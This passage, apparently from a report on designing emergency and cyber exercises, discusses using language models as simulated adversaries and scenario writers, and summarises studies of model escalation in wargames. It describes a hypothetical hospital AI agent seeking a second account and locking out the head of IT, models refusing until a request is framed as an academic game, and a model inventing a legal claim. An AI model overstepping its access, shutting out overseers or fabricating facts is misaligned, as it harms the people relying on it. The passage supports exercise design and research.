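An adaptive adversary makes teams hard to compare. Suppose a northern region keeps all its emergency departments open and a southern region loses four. The northern team may have made better decisions, or its attackers may have chosen a less effective route.

CyberForce, a US Department of Energy competition in which college teams defend small networks, has had trouble with both free and scripted attacks. Phan (2020) recalls in *Dispelling Myths of Red/Blue Cyber Competition Through Metrics* that before 2018 the red teams attacked more or less as they liked and concentrated on the teams that were easiest to break into. Organisers later planted the same weaknesses in every network. At the site run by Sandia National Laboratories, the red teams prepared scripted attacks for all the scored weaknesses to give each team a fair experience.

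This made the scores easier to compare but left the best teams with little to do. Of 22 planted weaknesses, an average of four worked, and the attackers never got into the networks of 20% of the teams. A team could win by finding and repairing the weaknesses, without showing that it could read its logs, notice an intruder or respond to one. The winners reportedly liked the scoring but thought the event was a poor way to learn. Afterwards, one unbreached team asked the attackers to run all their attacks against it with its defences lowered. These results come from a single student competition, and the attackers who recorded them could see only the machines they had entered. But any exercise that scripts its attacks for fairness could have the same problem.

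Phan recommends that organisers assume a breach. The attackers start inside every network, no team loses points for this, and the evaluators judge how each team responds. The hospital region's exercise already assumes a breach, because the gang controls the supplier's connection from the start.

Organisers can also fix the adversary's objective and leave its methods free. For example, every red cell could be told to make patient records unavailable at six hospitals by noon, by any route, with the same starting access, number of agents and adversary cycle. The evaluator then compares how many hospitals still have access to their records at noon and how long each board took to decide, and ignores the number of incidents, which depends on the route. However, the adversary can't switch from locking records to blackmail, so the exercise no longer tests how the board responds to such a change.

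A rule table allows a stricter comparison between teams. If every team faces the same table and the spreadsheet uses the same random numbers for the same hospital and cycle, any difference between the attacks two teams meet comes from what they decided and when. This requires the control cell to add no rules until the last team has played, so the adversary can't learn between runs. If the organisers also want free play by a human red cell, they can give every team the same attack for the first hour, score only that hour and then let the red cell do as it likes.

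A region that only wants to find out how its own plan fails doesn't need these compromises, because there are no other teams it has to treat fairly.

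## Using a language model to play the adversary

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can write a new move within seconds of anything the players do. A human red cell can also invent moves but eventually tires, and a rule table covers only the situations its writers foresaw. Generating moves with a model is easier than finding out whether they resemble what the adversary would do.

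### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. Wolfe (2026) explains in *Playing the Adversary* that the institute wanted to test the AI adversary, not to train the participants. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors near Svalbard, in waters where Norway controls the resources. The allies have to decide whether the platform is a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

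The game had five turns. Together they covered about 24 hours of game time according to the report's main text, but an appendix gives 24 hours to each turn. The attachés had thirty minutes per turn to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, though each country could still act alone. The model received the same scenario information and returned one Russian decision, which could combine several actions. A gamemaster checked its answers for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

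The institute's instructions to the model listed Russian priorities and assigned weights to several parts of the Russian state, with the greatest going to Putin's regime. They also included an escalation penalty, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by the same amount if diplomatic protests grew.

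An invented example shows how little a change of 0.1 may do. Suppose Norway tries to board the platform, and Russia can either block the boarding party with coastguard ships or fire a warning missile. Each institution scores both options out of ten. The designer multiplies each score by the institution's weight, adds up the results and subtracts the penalty:

| | Weight | Coastguard ships | Warning missile |
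|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency | 0.4 | 7 | 7 |
| Defence ministry | 0.3 | 6 | 9 |
| Foreign ministry | 0.3 | 6 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Escalation penalty | | 2 | 6 |
| Result | | 4.4 | 0.1 |

If the boarding counts as force, the defence ministry's weight rises to 0.4, and the results become 5.0 for the ships and 1.0 for the missile. The missile has gained only 0.3 points on the ships, so NATO would have to use force fifteen times before the missile came out ahead, and the George Mason game had only five turns. A language model also may not do this calculation. The weights are only part of the instructions it is given before it writes a decision, so the designer can't be sure how closely it follows them.

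The model produced coherent moves that combined military, diplomatic, economic and propaganda measures. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage that presented the boarding as aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. These moves split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. Some also said that the model's quick replies kept them under constant pressure, but this was because the waits were short in real time. In game time, Russia moved at most about once every five hours, so the game did not represent a machine-speed adversary.

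Four outside specialists on Russia reviewed the model's play, and they and the attachés found several faults. The model was too rational, never making a nuclear threat or taking a disproportionate step. One specialist remarked that the Kremlin is not always logical and measured. The model also escalated predictably, by similar steps whatever NATO did. Wolfe blames the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution, and the broad range of text models learn from, which she thinks pushes them towards consensus. The model gave thin reasons for its choices because it was instructed to give two or three sentences on strategy and one line per institution, but not the options it had rejected. It was also unclear what the model's Russia was trying to achieve. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no visible Russian aim.

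These judgements are about plausibility, and they come from a single game. No human team played Russia in the same scenario, so nobody knows whether a human red cell would have been less predictable or divided the allies more. The model was also not the latest. Wolfe calls it ChatGPT 4.0, which suggests the GPT-4 family launched in 2023, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 three months before the game. Newer models may not have some of these faults, but others, such as the missing objective, came from the instructions and would probably recur.

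### Language models in simulated crises

Before using a model as an adversary, a planner needs to know whether it tends to escalate, because a model that always escalates is as predictable as one that never does. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models for this tendency. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The study ran each model through three opening situations, ten times each, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

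None of the five models significantly de-escalated over the 14 days, and in some games the escalation score jumped by more than half in a single turn. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the game began without a conflict. About 0.2% of its actions in those games were nuclear attacks, an average of 1.2 per game, since the countries took nearly 600 actions per game between them. GPT-4 made no nuclear attacks, while GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, made about 20 per game.

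*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national-security experts, 214 people in all, with similar teams simulated by three language models. The scenario was a crisis between American and Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The newer models matched the humans on fewer actions, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The simulated players also hardly disagreed, and the paper calls their discussions a "farcical harmony".

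The models in both studies are out of date, but *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found heavy escalation in newer ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time from about thirty options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

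Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. Without a deadline, its highest escalation in a typical game was 175 on Payne's scale, where 125 means nuclear signalling such as an alert. With a deadline, it was 900, a level above an open threat of strategic nuclear strikes. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories from those without, so Payne cannot attribute the whole change to time pressure.

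*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers cleaner evidence on the effect of telling models when a game will end. Four models played 320 games, 80 under each set of rules. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and in all of the games that the models knew would last exactly ten rounds.

Other games produced much less escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The countries avoided war, even when Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the countries used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times.

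People may also be more aggressive than AI. In December 2023, George Mason University's National Security Institute had a human council and an AI council each advise on a Taiwan crisis, with human staff playing China against both. The institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes the design, and its *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report* (2024) reports that the human players were consistently more aggressive.

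### Why the findings on escalation differ

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behave differently under identical instructions, but small changes to a model's settings and instructions can matter as much. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, rebuilt the eight-country game with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering its temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. With the temperature left at 1, asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57%. That request added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800.

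Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. In the Taiwan Strait game, Lamparth and colleagues sometimes told the models the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation of the crisis. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when given these priorities.

The rules of the game are another likely cause, particularly what goal the designer sets and how the model makes its moves:

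| Game | Goal | Moves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Each country's own aims, some in conflict | List of 27 actions | All five models escalated |
| Payne | Victory conditions set by the game | List of about 30 actions | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, early versions | None, so the players set their own | Free text | No war |
| League and Dawson, final version | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Free text | Nuclear use |
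| Wolfe | Priorities, but no overall objective | Free text | Steady pressure short of war |

The table fits League and Dawson's suggestion that an explicit goal causes escalation, but the games differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation, which is that models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy that covers threats and resolve at length but has little on how to accept defeat. League and Dawson propose an experiment that could help settle the matter by using one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and varying only whether the designer sets the goal and whether the model picks from a list. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs.

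Rules about chance matter too. To represent accidents, Payne's games occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more extreme one. This rule produced two of the tournament's three moves of all-out nuclear war, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to the rule for this reason. Exercise planners often add accidents of this kind, and if the accidents can only make matters worse, they will make any player look more aggressive.

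Results also depend on what researchers count. Payne's 95% is the share of games in which either side used a tactical nuclear weapon at least once, while Rivera and colleagues' 0.2% is a share of individual actions. GPT-3.5 would look far more dangerous by Payne's measure than by Rivera and colleagues'.

A planner therefore has to measure whether a given model escalates in the exercise's own scenario and under its rules, rather than rely on existing results.

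### Imitating a government or representing an AI

A model that plays Russia is imitating people, so it should be judged by how closely its decisions resemble those of Russian leaders. Researchers can compare its moves with history. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), for example, compares models' actions with a database of how governments behaved in territorial disputes between superpowers from 1945 to 2015. But a model may just repeat history it has read. When League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

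Testing a model on events that happened after its training avoids this problem. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) gave models only the information available at each stage of that year's conflict in the Middle East. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about ambiguous politics among many parties. Most crisis exercises about governments concern that kind of politics, so a good answer about oil supplies is weak evidence that a model can play a foreign ministry.

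Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by models provide data on models and little on how people would fight. This is a serious objection to using such games to predict what a government would do. It is weaker when the adversary in the scenario is an AI system, because the game is then about how AI systems behave.

Behaving like a person may even be a fault in an AI adversary. The specialists at George Mason complained that the model's Russia had no bottlenecks, no corruption and no garbled orders. An AI agent might well coordinate its actions that smoothly, and it would have no president's pride to protect. It should instead fail in the ways real AI agents do, such as by relying on a password that doesn't work.

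Nobody can compare a future AI system with the model that plays it, so realism has to be judged by a more modest standard. The agent's moves should be possible with the access the scenario gives it and should follow from its task. It should have only the information it could have observed, and it should keep to the adversary cycle in the specification. Within those limits, the planner should want a range of behaviour, because a single convincing performance may be wrong in ways that nobody in the exercise can detect.

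It also helps to give the model a task instead of a character, because a model told to play a rogue AI may reproduce the plot of a film. For example, a model could be told to merge duplicate patient records by Friday, and then told that its account no longer works. It must then either find another way to continue or stop. If it asks for a second account, that is a small piece of evidence about how this model behaves under these instructions, but weak evidence about other models or about what this one would do with real accounts.

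The planner can check whether the model is copying plots from fiction by changing the setting. If the same instructions, applied to a library catalogue, still produce speeches about survival and freedom, it probably is.

### Writing the instructions

In the earlier scenario of the record-merging agent, a colleague in the control cell played the agent from a written brief. A language model could replace the colleague. Routine merging would continue at ten records a minute without it, and the control cell would consult the model only when the managers blocked the agent or wrote to it. The planner has six things to settle first:

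1. **Goal.** State the task and when it counts as finished. Wolfe recommends fixing an overall objective at the start and letting the gamemaster see it throughout. Because a deadline can change a model's behaviour, the planner should try the instructions with and without "by Friday", and should never mention when the exercise itself ends.
2. **Permitted information.** As with the rule table, limit the model to what the agent could observe. Its instructions should leave out the managers' conversation, the list of injects and the evaluator's aims.
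3. **Memory.** Keep a written log of what the agent has done and learned, and supply it with every request. Models can lose track of earlier events or invent new ones in a long game. Payne's games gave more weight to recent turns but kept major betrayals in the record, which suits a human leader better than a program with complete logs.
4. **Move format.** A fixed list of actions makes runs easy to compare, but it excludes any move that the designer didn't think of. Free text allows surprises and gives the adjudicator more work. A good compromise is a free choice of action reported in fixed fields.
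5. **Rejected alternatives.** Ask the model to consider at least two other moves before it chooses, and to record why it rejected them. Wolfe proposes this to make the adversary's reasons easier to follow.
6. **Human veto.** Name one person who may reject a move that is impossible, outside the agent's reach or unsafe for the exercise. This person should not reject a move for being inconvenient, and should log every veto.

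When the head of IT withdraws the agent's account, the model might return a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Request a new account and give the merging job as the reason |
| Access used | The supplier's account-request form |
| Expected result | A new account within 20 minutes |
| Rejected: wait for the engineer at six | Would put the Friday deadline at risk |
| Rejected: ask a nurse for her password | The task does not authorise it |
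| False statements in this move | None |

The control cell gives the managers only the result, such as an unfamiliar account in their logs. The evaluator keeps the rest for the discussion afterwards. The recorded reasons are not a reliable account of how the model reached its decision, since League and Dawson list falsely reported reasoning among the known faults of language models. The reasons are still useful for spotting a move unrelated to the goal.

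The veto is practical only because the control cell consults the model occasionally. If every move came from the model, at one a minute, the person checking them would hold up play just as a slow umpire does. Routine moves should therefore come from a rule table, and the model should be used only when the agent changes its approach.

### Refusals and invented facts

A model may refuse to play the adversary. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), researchers wrote nine rounds of worsening conflict between two invented countries and asked models to choose the tenth move. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

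A planner can reduce refusals by telling the model, truthfully, that this is an exercise. But a model may act differently when it is told that nothing is real. Rivera and colleagues chose not to tell their models that they were in a simulation. The planner can test both versions to see whether the difference matters. Some AI companies have prohibited military uses, so the planner may also want to check the company's terms of use early.

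Someone in the control cell should have a move ready in case the model refuses during play. If the agent did nothing, players would take this for restraint and might credit their own defence. A partial refusal is harder to notice. The model keeps answering but chooses milder moves than the brief allows, perhaps because of its safety training. Payne suspects such training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines, though he says outsiders cannot prove it.

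The gamemaster at George Mason did not catch some facts that the model invented. The model offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform under a 1974 convention on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché had to point out that the convention does not provide for such zones.

The false zone was also one of the model's successes, because it made the allies argue over how to answer a baseless legal claim. A government might make such a claim on purpose, and an AI agent could similarly tell a help desk, falsely, that an engineer had approved its request. Players can learn from a deliberate lie, whereas a mistake about the world only makes them doubt the exercise, so the record above has a field in which the model must list any false statements in its move. The person with the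 veto then checks everything else against a list of fixed facts about the hospital, its staff and its systems. For an exercise about a foreign country, that person should be a specialist on it.

### Trial runs

The same instructions can produce different games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. The benchmark therefore repeats its runs and randomizes the order of the possible answers.

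Before the exercise, a colleague should play the managers' most likely responses and run the model against them many times. Ten runs are too few to rule out rare behaviour. If a behaviour has probability *p* per run, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A behaviour that never appears in ten runs could therefore still occur in up to 26% of games, at 95% confidence. Thirty runs without it lower that limit to just under 10%, and sixty to about 5%. The written limits and the veto have to prevent any single move that could ruin the exercise, such as the agent deleting every record in the first minute.

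Lowering the temperature makes runs more alike, but in Elbaum and Panter's games it also made the countries less aggressive. The planner should choose the temperature before the trials and keep it for the exercise. The planner should also keep the exact version of the model, which an AI company may update between the rehearsal and the exercise. Running a copy on the organisation's own computers avoids this, though the most advanced models may not be available to run that way.

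Repetition can't remove a bias that every run shares. A model that avoids confrontation will avoid it in all sixty trials, and the average will look stable. Running the same brief on another company's model may expose the bias, although two models trained on similar text may share it.

Trials are also useful after the exercise. Suppose the agent responded to the loss of its account by locking out the head of IT, and the managers spent an hour recovering. The control cell can return to that moment, give the model the same log and ask for its move twenty times. If it locks her out only once, the managers faced an unusual attack, and the evaluator should say so before anyone rewrites the plan to address it.

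### Blind comparison with human red cells

The George Mason game had no human team playing Russia from the same instructions as the model. A planner can add such a team before the exercise, without involving the players. Two or three experienced people play the hospital's agent, using the same brief and information as the model and facing the same responses from the managers. An editor then puts the human and model moves into the same fields and plain wording, because style alone could reveal which moves are the model's.

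If the model is playing a foreign government, the judges should be specialists on that government. If it is playing an AI agent, they should include people who have built or tested agents, and a hospital manager who can say which moves would have changed a decision. The judges rate each move on whether it was possible, whether it served the agent's aim and whether the managers would have learned from facing it. They guess who wrote the move only after rating it.

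A judge who was only guessing would pick out the model's move in 15 or more of 20 pairs about once in fifty attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a score that high. If the model is playing a government, being easy to pick out is a bad sign, and the judges' reasons show what to correct. If it is playing an AI agent, being easy to pick out may mean only that the human team behaved like people. The ratings then matter more, particularly on whether the model found possible moves that the human team missed.

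The rest of the exercise should stay the same during this test. In its first wargame experiment with AI, held on 28 November 2025, the NATO Joint Warfare Centre instead used AI in all parts of the game at once, according to its *From Strategy to Code* (2025). This suited its aim of studying how people and AI work together, but it makes the effect of AI in any one part hard to measure.

The practical reason to use a model is that human red cells are scarce. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, argue that AI could give more young officers an opponent that adapts, which at present takes experienced staff and long preparation. They offer more argument than evidence, but they sensibly judge such a system by the decisions it teaches people to make, not by its complexity. The planner should keep the rule table if the hospital's managers would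 learn as much from it. If the model finds good moves but also makes errors, the planner can have it suggest three moves and let a human red cell choose one.

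## Using AI to write scenarios and injects

Planners can use a language model to draft a scenario before the exercise, adapt it for different sites, or write injects during play in response to the players. They have weeks to check a draft scenario but perhaps two minutes to check a live inject, so these uses need different safeguards.

### Drafting a scenario beforehand

The main reason to use AI is to save money and time. Hays and White (2024), in *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, reported that a tabletop run by an outside security firm usually costs $30,000 to $50,000, and that CISA suggests at least three months of planning. They gave ChatGPT one paragraph of instructions for an exercise on phishing at a large university, and it began running the exercise immediately. They also proposed "micro-tabletops", in which, for example, the engineer in charge of a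 company's login system practises alone every week. In this early paper, Hays and White demonstrated the idea only with sample output, and did not measure the quality of the scenarios or whether anyone learned from them.

In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Tabletop Exercise Development* (2025), the Center for Internet Security advises American state and local governments, many of which lack the staff or money to write exercises. The Center expects AI to make scenarios quicker to write and easier to tailor, but warns that users must supply detailed data and prompts. For the hospital's record-merging agent, the planner would supply the aims of the exercise, the agent's brief, the players' jobs and the assumption that the exercise is meant to disprove. It is best to ask for a bare timeline and correct it before asking for any emails, because a mistake in the timeline will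 otherwise reappear in every text. Someone who knows the hospital then approves each text before it goes on the list of injects.

Vykopal and colleagues (2026) have more practical experience. They ran 25 exercises for 743 trainees, mostly students, between October 2024 and March 2026. AI tools helped them rewrite emails in a character's voice, produce variants of injects and find gaps in the conditions that trigger injects. The tools did not replace human judgement about what an exercise should achieve or how hard it should be. These lessons come from trainees' questionnaires and discussions among instructors, and the team did not compare exercises written with and without AI.

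### The consistency record

Injects written one at a time can easily contradict each other. A planner can prevent much of this by keeping a list of the scenario's fixed facts (a consistency record) and giving it to the model with every request.

Härer (2026), in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, limited a language model's role in creating a classroom exercise in which students investigate a phishing email that leads to ransomware. He specified the events, evidence, alerts, tasks and some of the expected answers in one file. The model wrote only the descriptions of seven alerts and could not change a time, an address or a name. A separate program then checked the whole exercise against the file.

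Härer tested the checking program by planting four errors: a task that referred to missing evidence, an event placed before its cause, a question without an answer and an altered computer address. The program caught all four and raised no false alarms on the correct version. But he tested only one exercise, chose errors that the program was built to catch, and did not measure learning. The program also did not check whether the model's sentences were true.

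The hospital's record can be a simple table:

| Fact | Entry | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | Penicillin allergy missing, Monday 07:40 | Pharmacist |
| The supplier's engineer | Reads the log at 18:00 and can stop the agent | Supplier, and the hospital if it asks |
| Agent's second account | Opens 20 minutes after the hospital withdraws the first | Anyone who reads the hospital's account logs |
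| Backup in the safe | Unaltered | Head of IT |

The model might draft an email from the help desk at ten o'clock that says, "Our engineer is looking at the log now." A program like Härer's would pass it because every name and time is valid. But the managers would reasonably stop looking for the engineer, the only person who can stop the agent. Härer suggests that future software could extract the claims from such sentences and check them. Until then, the person who approves injects has to check each inject against the record, and add any new facts from approved injects to it.

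### Versions for several sites

If the twelve hospitals in the region each want their own version, the planner should first fix the adversary, the timing and the decisions that players face, which have to stay the same in every version. Each hospital then fills in a sheet with its own job titles, systems and suppliers, and the model rewrites the injects to match. With 20 injects per hospital, one person would need twelve hours to check all 240 at three minutes each, but a non-playing staff member at each hospital could check that hospital's 20 in an hour. The planner still has to compare the versions, because a helpful detail added at one hospital makes its exercise easier.

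Changing only the local details doesn't make a scenario new, so a hospital that has played one version will learn little from its neighbour's. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an earlier system that shuffled ready-made fragments, and proposes varying the structure of the simulated network as well.

### Injects written during play

During play, a member of the control cell enters the players' latest action in the consistency record and asks the model to draft a reply from a sender such as the supplier or a journalist. The request should include only facts that the sender could know. A second person approves the draft, changes it or replaces it with a prepared text before the control cell releases it.

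Approval can easily become a bottleneck. If each of twelve hospitals sends three questions an hour and each draft reply takes two minutes to check, an hour of play creates 72 minutes of checking. Prepared templates should answer the routine questions. If they cover two-thirds of all questions, the approver has 24 minutes of checking an hour and can give the unusual questions more thought.

There is very little evidence on how well AI writes scenarios and injects. *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) turns a cybersecurity card game into a browser game with language models as teammates and a tutor. Its injects are cards triggered by particular dice rolls, and the models do not write them. Four graduate students tried the game, without a control group. All four answered all three quiz questions correctly, but they had taken no quiz beforehand, so the scores can't show that they learned anything.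 They rated their willingness to use the AI version at 4.25 out of 5, against 2.25 for the physical cards, but the study did not give them the physical cards to play with.

Watkins and colleagues have designed a platform that generates injects in response to players' decisions. They have published only a plan for evaluating it because their ethics board had not yet approved the research, according to Vykopal and colleagues. The platform draws on sources such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques seen in real attacks. This is a sound way to keep injects realistic, but it also ties them to what attackers have already done.

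### Does a model return the usual threats?

The main objection to AI-written scenarios is that they tend to repeat familiar threats. Language models learn from existing text, which contains a lot about ransomware and phishing but almost nothing about cyberattacks without precedent. A model asked for "a realistic crisis at a hospital" will therefore probably produce a ransomware attack. Because AI makes scenarios cheaper, a hospital that used to rehearse ransomware once a year can now do so every week, with new names and details that make each exercise look different. Its staff may become as set in their method as the subjects in Luchins's water jar experiments. If other hospitals use the same model, they will all neglect the same threats.

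Several studies have found that models repeat themselves. *NoveltyBench* (2025) tested twenty leading models and found that all lacked variety, and that larger models in a family tended to give less varied answers than smaller ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions. Each model tended to repeat itself, and models from different companies gave similar answers, sometimes in the same phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same general pattern with 23 models in 13 languages, so writing the prompt in another language is unlikely to help much.

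The effect is probably smaller than *Artificial Hivemind* suggests. That study counted two answers as converging if their text similarity exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20 to 32% of pairs exceed that threshold even when the two answers give different ideas in response to the same question. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues found that about 80% of models' metaphors for time used a river, but people have also made that comparison since antiquity.

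In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each, then sorted every idea by setting, need and type of product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories, compared with 89 for GPT-4o's.

Newer models may not solve the problem of limited variety. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that recent models produced more varied product ideas than older ones, but less varied ideas than people did. Deng and colleagues found that the first ideas from different sessions were more alike with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-4o. The two studies used different measures, so both results may be right. The result from Deng and colleagues is the greater concern for a planner who accepts a model's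 first draft.

All this research concerns products, metaphors and general questions, so its percentages don't carry over to crisis scenarios. A planner can test this directly by giving a model the same prompt in twenty fresh sessions and sorting the drafts by the features in the morphological analysis table, such as who started the AI system and what it is working towards. The test also needs outlines that colleagues write from the same prompt, without AI and without consulting each other. If most of the model's drafts describe a criminal gang that wants money, the objection holds for that prompt. If most of the colleagues' outlines do too, the hospital already had the same problem without AI.

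### Getting less familiar scenarios

The planner can choose an unusual combination of features and leave only the writing to the model, so that the model's habits no longer determine the threat. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that can help with this choice. It takes a list of possible events and their rules, and finds every outcome that a short chain of events can reach. It does not rank outcomes by likelihood, so it does not favour familiar ones. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021, with six countries and up to five events, it put five of the 15 possible pairs at war, including all three that had gone to war by January 2026. In a second test, on shipping, it found the blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea but missed the factory stoppages that followed. These results are encouraging, but both tests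 used past events, and knowing what had happened could have influenced the researchers when they wrote the rules.

Asking for originality seems to do less. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to work out what most models would say and then do something else. The wording became more varied, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.97, which could easily be chance. Deng and colleagues had more success when they had the model imitate a randomly chosen ordinary person in each session, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. This raised the number of combinations from 89 to 208, the same as for the human group, while imitating famous fitness entrepreneurs gave only 164. Variety rose above the human level when the model also had to list short titles and make them more different before developing them. A planner could use personas such as a night porter,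 a payroll clerk and a beekeeper in the same way.

Using several models also helps, at least with product ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues found that pooling ideas from different companies' models increased variety, even though *Artificial Hivemind* had found those models' answers similar. Expanding the pool from 100 to 1,000 ideas brought it close to covering the range of human ideas, but the models still rarely reached some areas that people had explored. A pool that large also takes time to read, unless another model is trusted to sort it.

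Having the model work from a human red cell's outline looks the most promising. In Terwiesch and colleagues' tests, an AI system that found solutions to needs identified by people was particularly good at restoring variety. For an exercise, the red cell could supply the weakness and the adversary's aim, and the model could work out what each department would see hour by hour. This helps only if the outline itself is unfamiliar, and people can also choose familiar scenarios without AI, as the officials who planned Britain's influenza exercises did.

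Finally, the planner can reject drafts that resemble past exercises. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes a system in which the model writing AI test scenarios never sees earlier ones, because seeing them might lead it to produce only small variations. A separate step checks for variety. A planner can do the same by leaving past exercises out of the prompt and comparing each draft with them afterwards.

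The comparison should use features instead of wording. In Deng and colleagues' data, a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope had a text similarity of 0.71, while two people's nearly identical suggestions about eating fruit scored 0.37. For example, the hospital could reject any draft that keeps more than four of the seven assumptions its past exercises shared. This rule will let some nonsense through, so a person still has to judge whether the remaining drafts are possible.

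The planner should check the finished text as well, since a model may add familiar elements. For example, adding a ransom note to the scenario about the record-merging agent would turn it back into an exercise about criminals.

### Disclosing weaknesses to the model's provider

A prompt detailed enough to produce a useful scenario may also be a good guide to attacking the hospital. It might reveal that only one engineer can stop the agent, or that the night manager never answers the phone. The Cyber Readiness Institute (2026) warns that employees who put documents into public AI tools raise their company's risk of exposing confidential information. Outsiders may also try to extract it. In *Prompt Injections*, the Center for Internet Security reports that attackers are already testing hidden instructions that make AI systems reveal sensitive information, and advises governments to adopt an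 acceptable use policy. Using models from several companies helps with variety, but it also sends the same confidential information to more companies.

The planner can withhold most of these details by having the model write about an invented hospital, then adding the real names and systems on the hospital's own computer. The provider could still link the weakness to the real hospital if it knows which hospital holds the account. Vykopal and colleagues suggest smaller models that organisations can run themselves, and Härer's software works with either a local model or an outside service. Smaller models usually perform worse, but this matters less if people have already decided the facts and the model only has to write a plausible email from a help desk.

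Using an AI model to write injects during play may disclose the most information, because the control cell sends it the players' real decisions and mistakes. A hospital that would not email its evaluator's notes to a software company should run the model locally for this task or have people write the injects.

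## Running live-fire cyber exercises against automated attackers

In a live-fire exercise, an AI adversary's moves have to work on real machines, whereas in a tabletop exercise the players only have to find them believable. Nobody has to adjudicate whether a stolen password opens a server, because the login either works or fails. An automated attacker can also keep its own pace without anyone stopping the clock. However, the organisers have to build a network worth attacking and decide how aggressive the attacker can be, given that the participants are there to learn.

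### How Locked Shields works

Locked Shields, run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, is the best-known exercise of this kind. NATO CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports that the 2026 exercise involved more than 4,000 people from 41 nations, in 16 blue teams. Each team played a rapid reaction unit sent to help Berylia, a fictional ally under attack, and connected from its own country. Teams spent 13 to 21 April learning the network and defended it on 22 and 23 April, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026).

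*Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) divides a blue team's work into four stages. Before the attacks start, the team looks for weaknesses in its 140 or more machines, including backdoors that the red team planted. It then detects and blocks attacks, reports on them, and restores damaged systems from backups or with the organisers' help.

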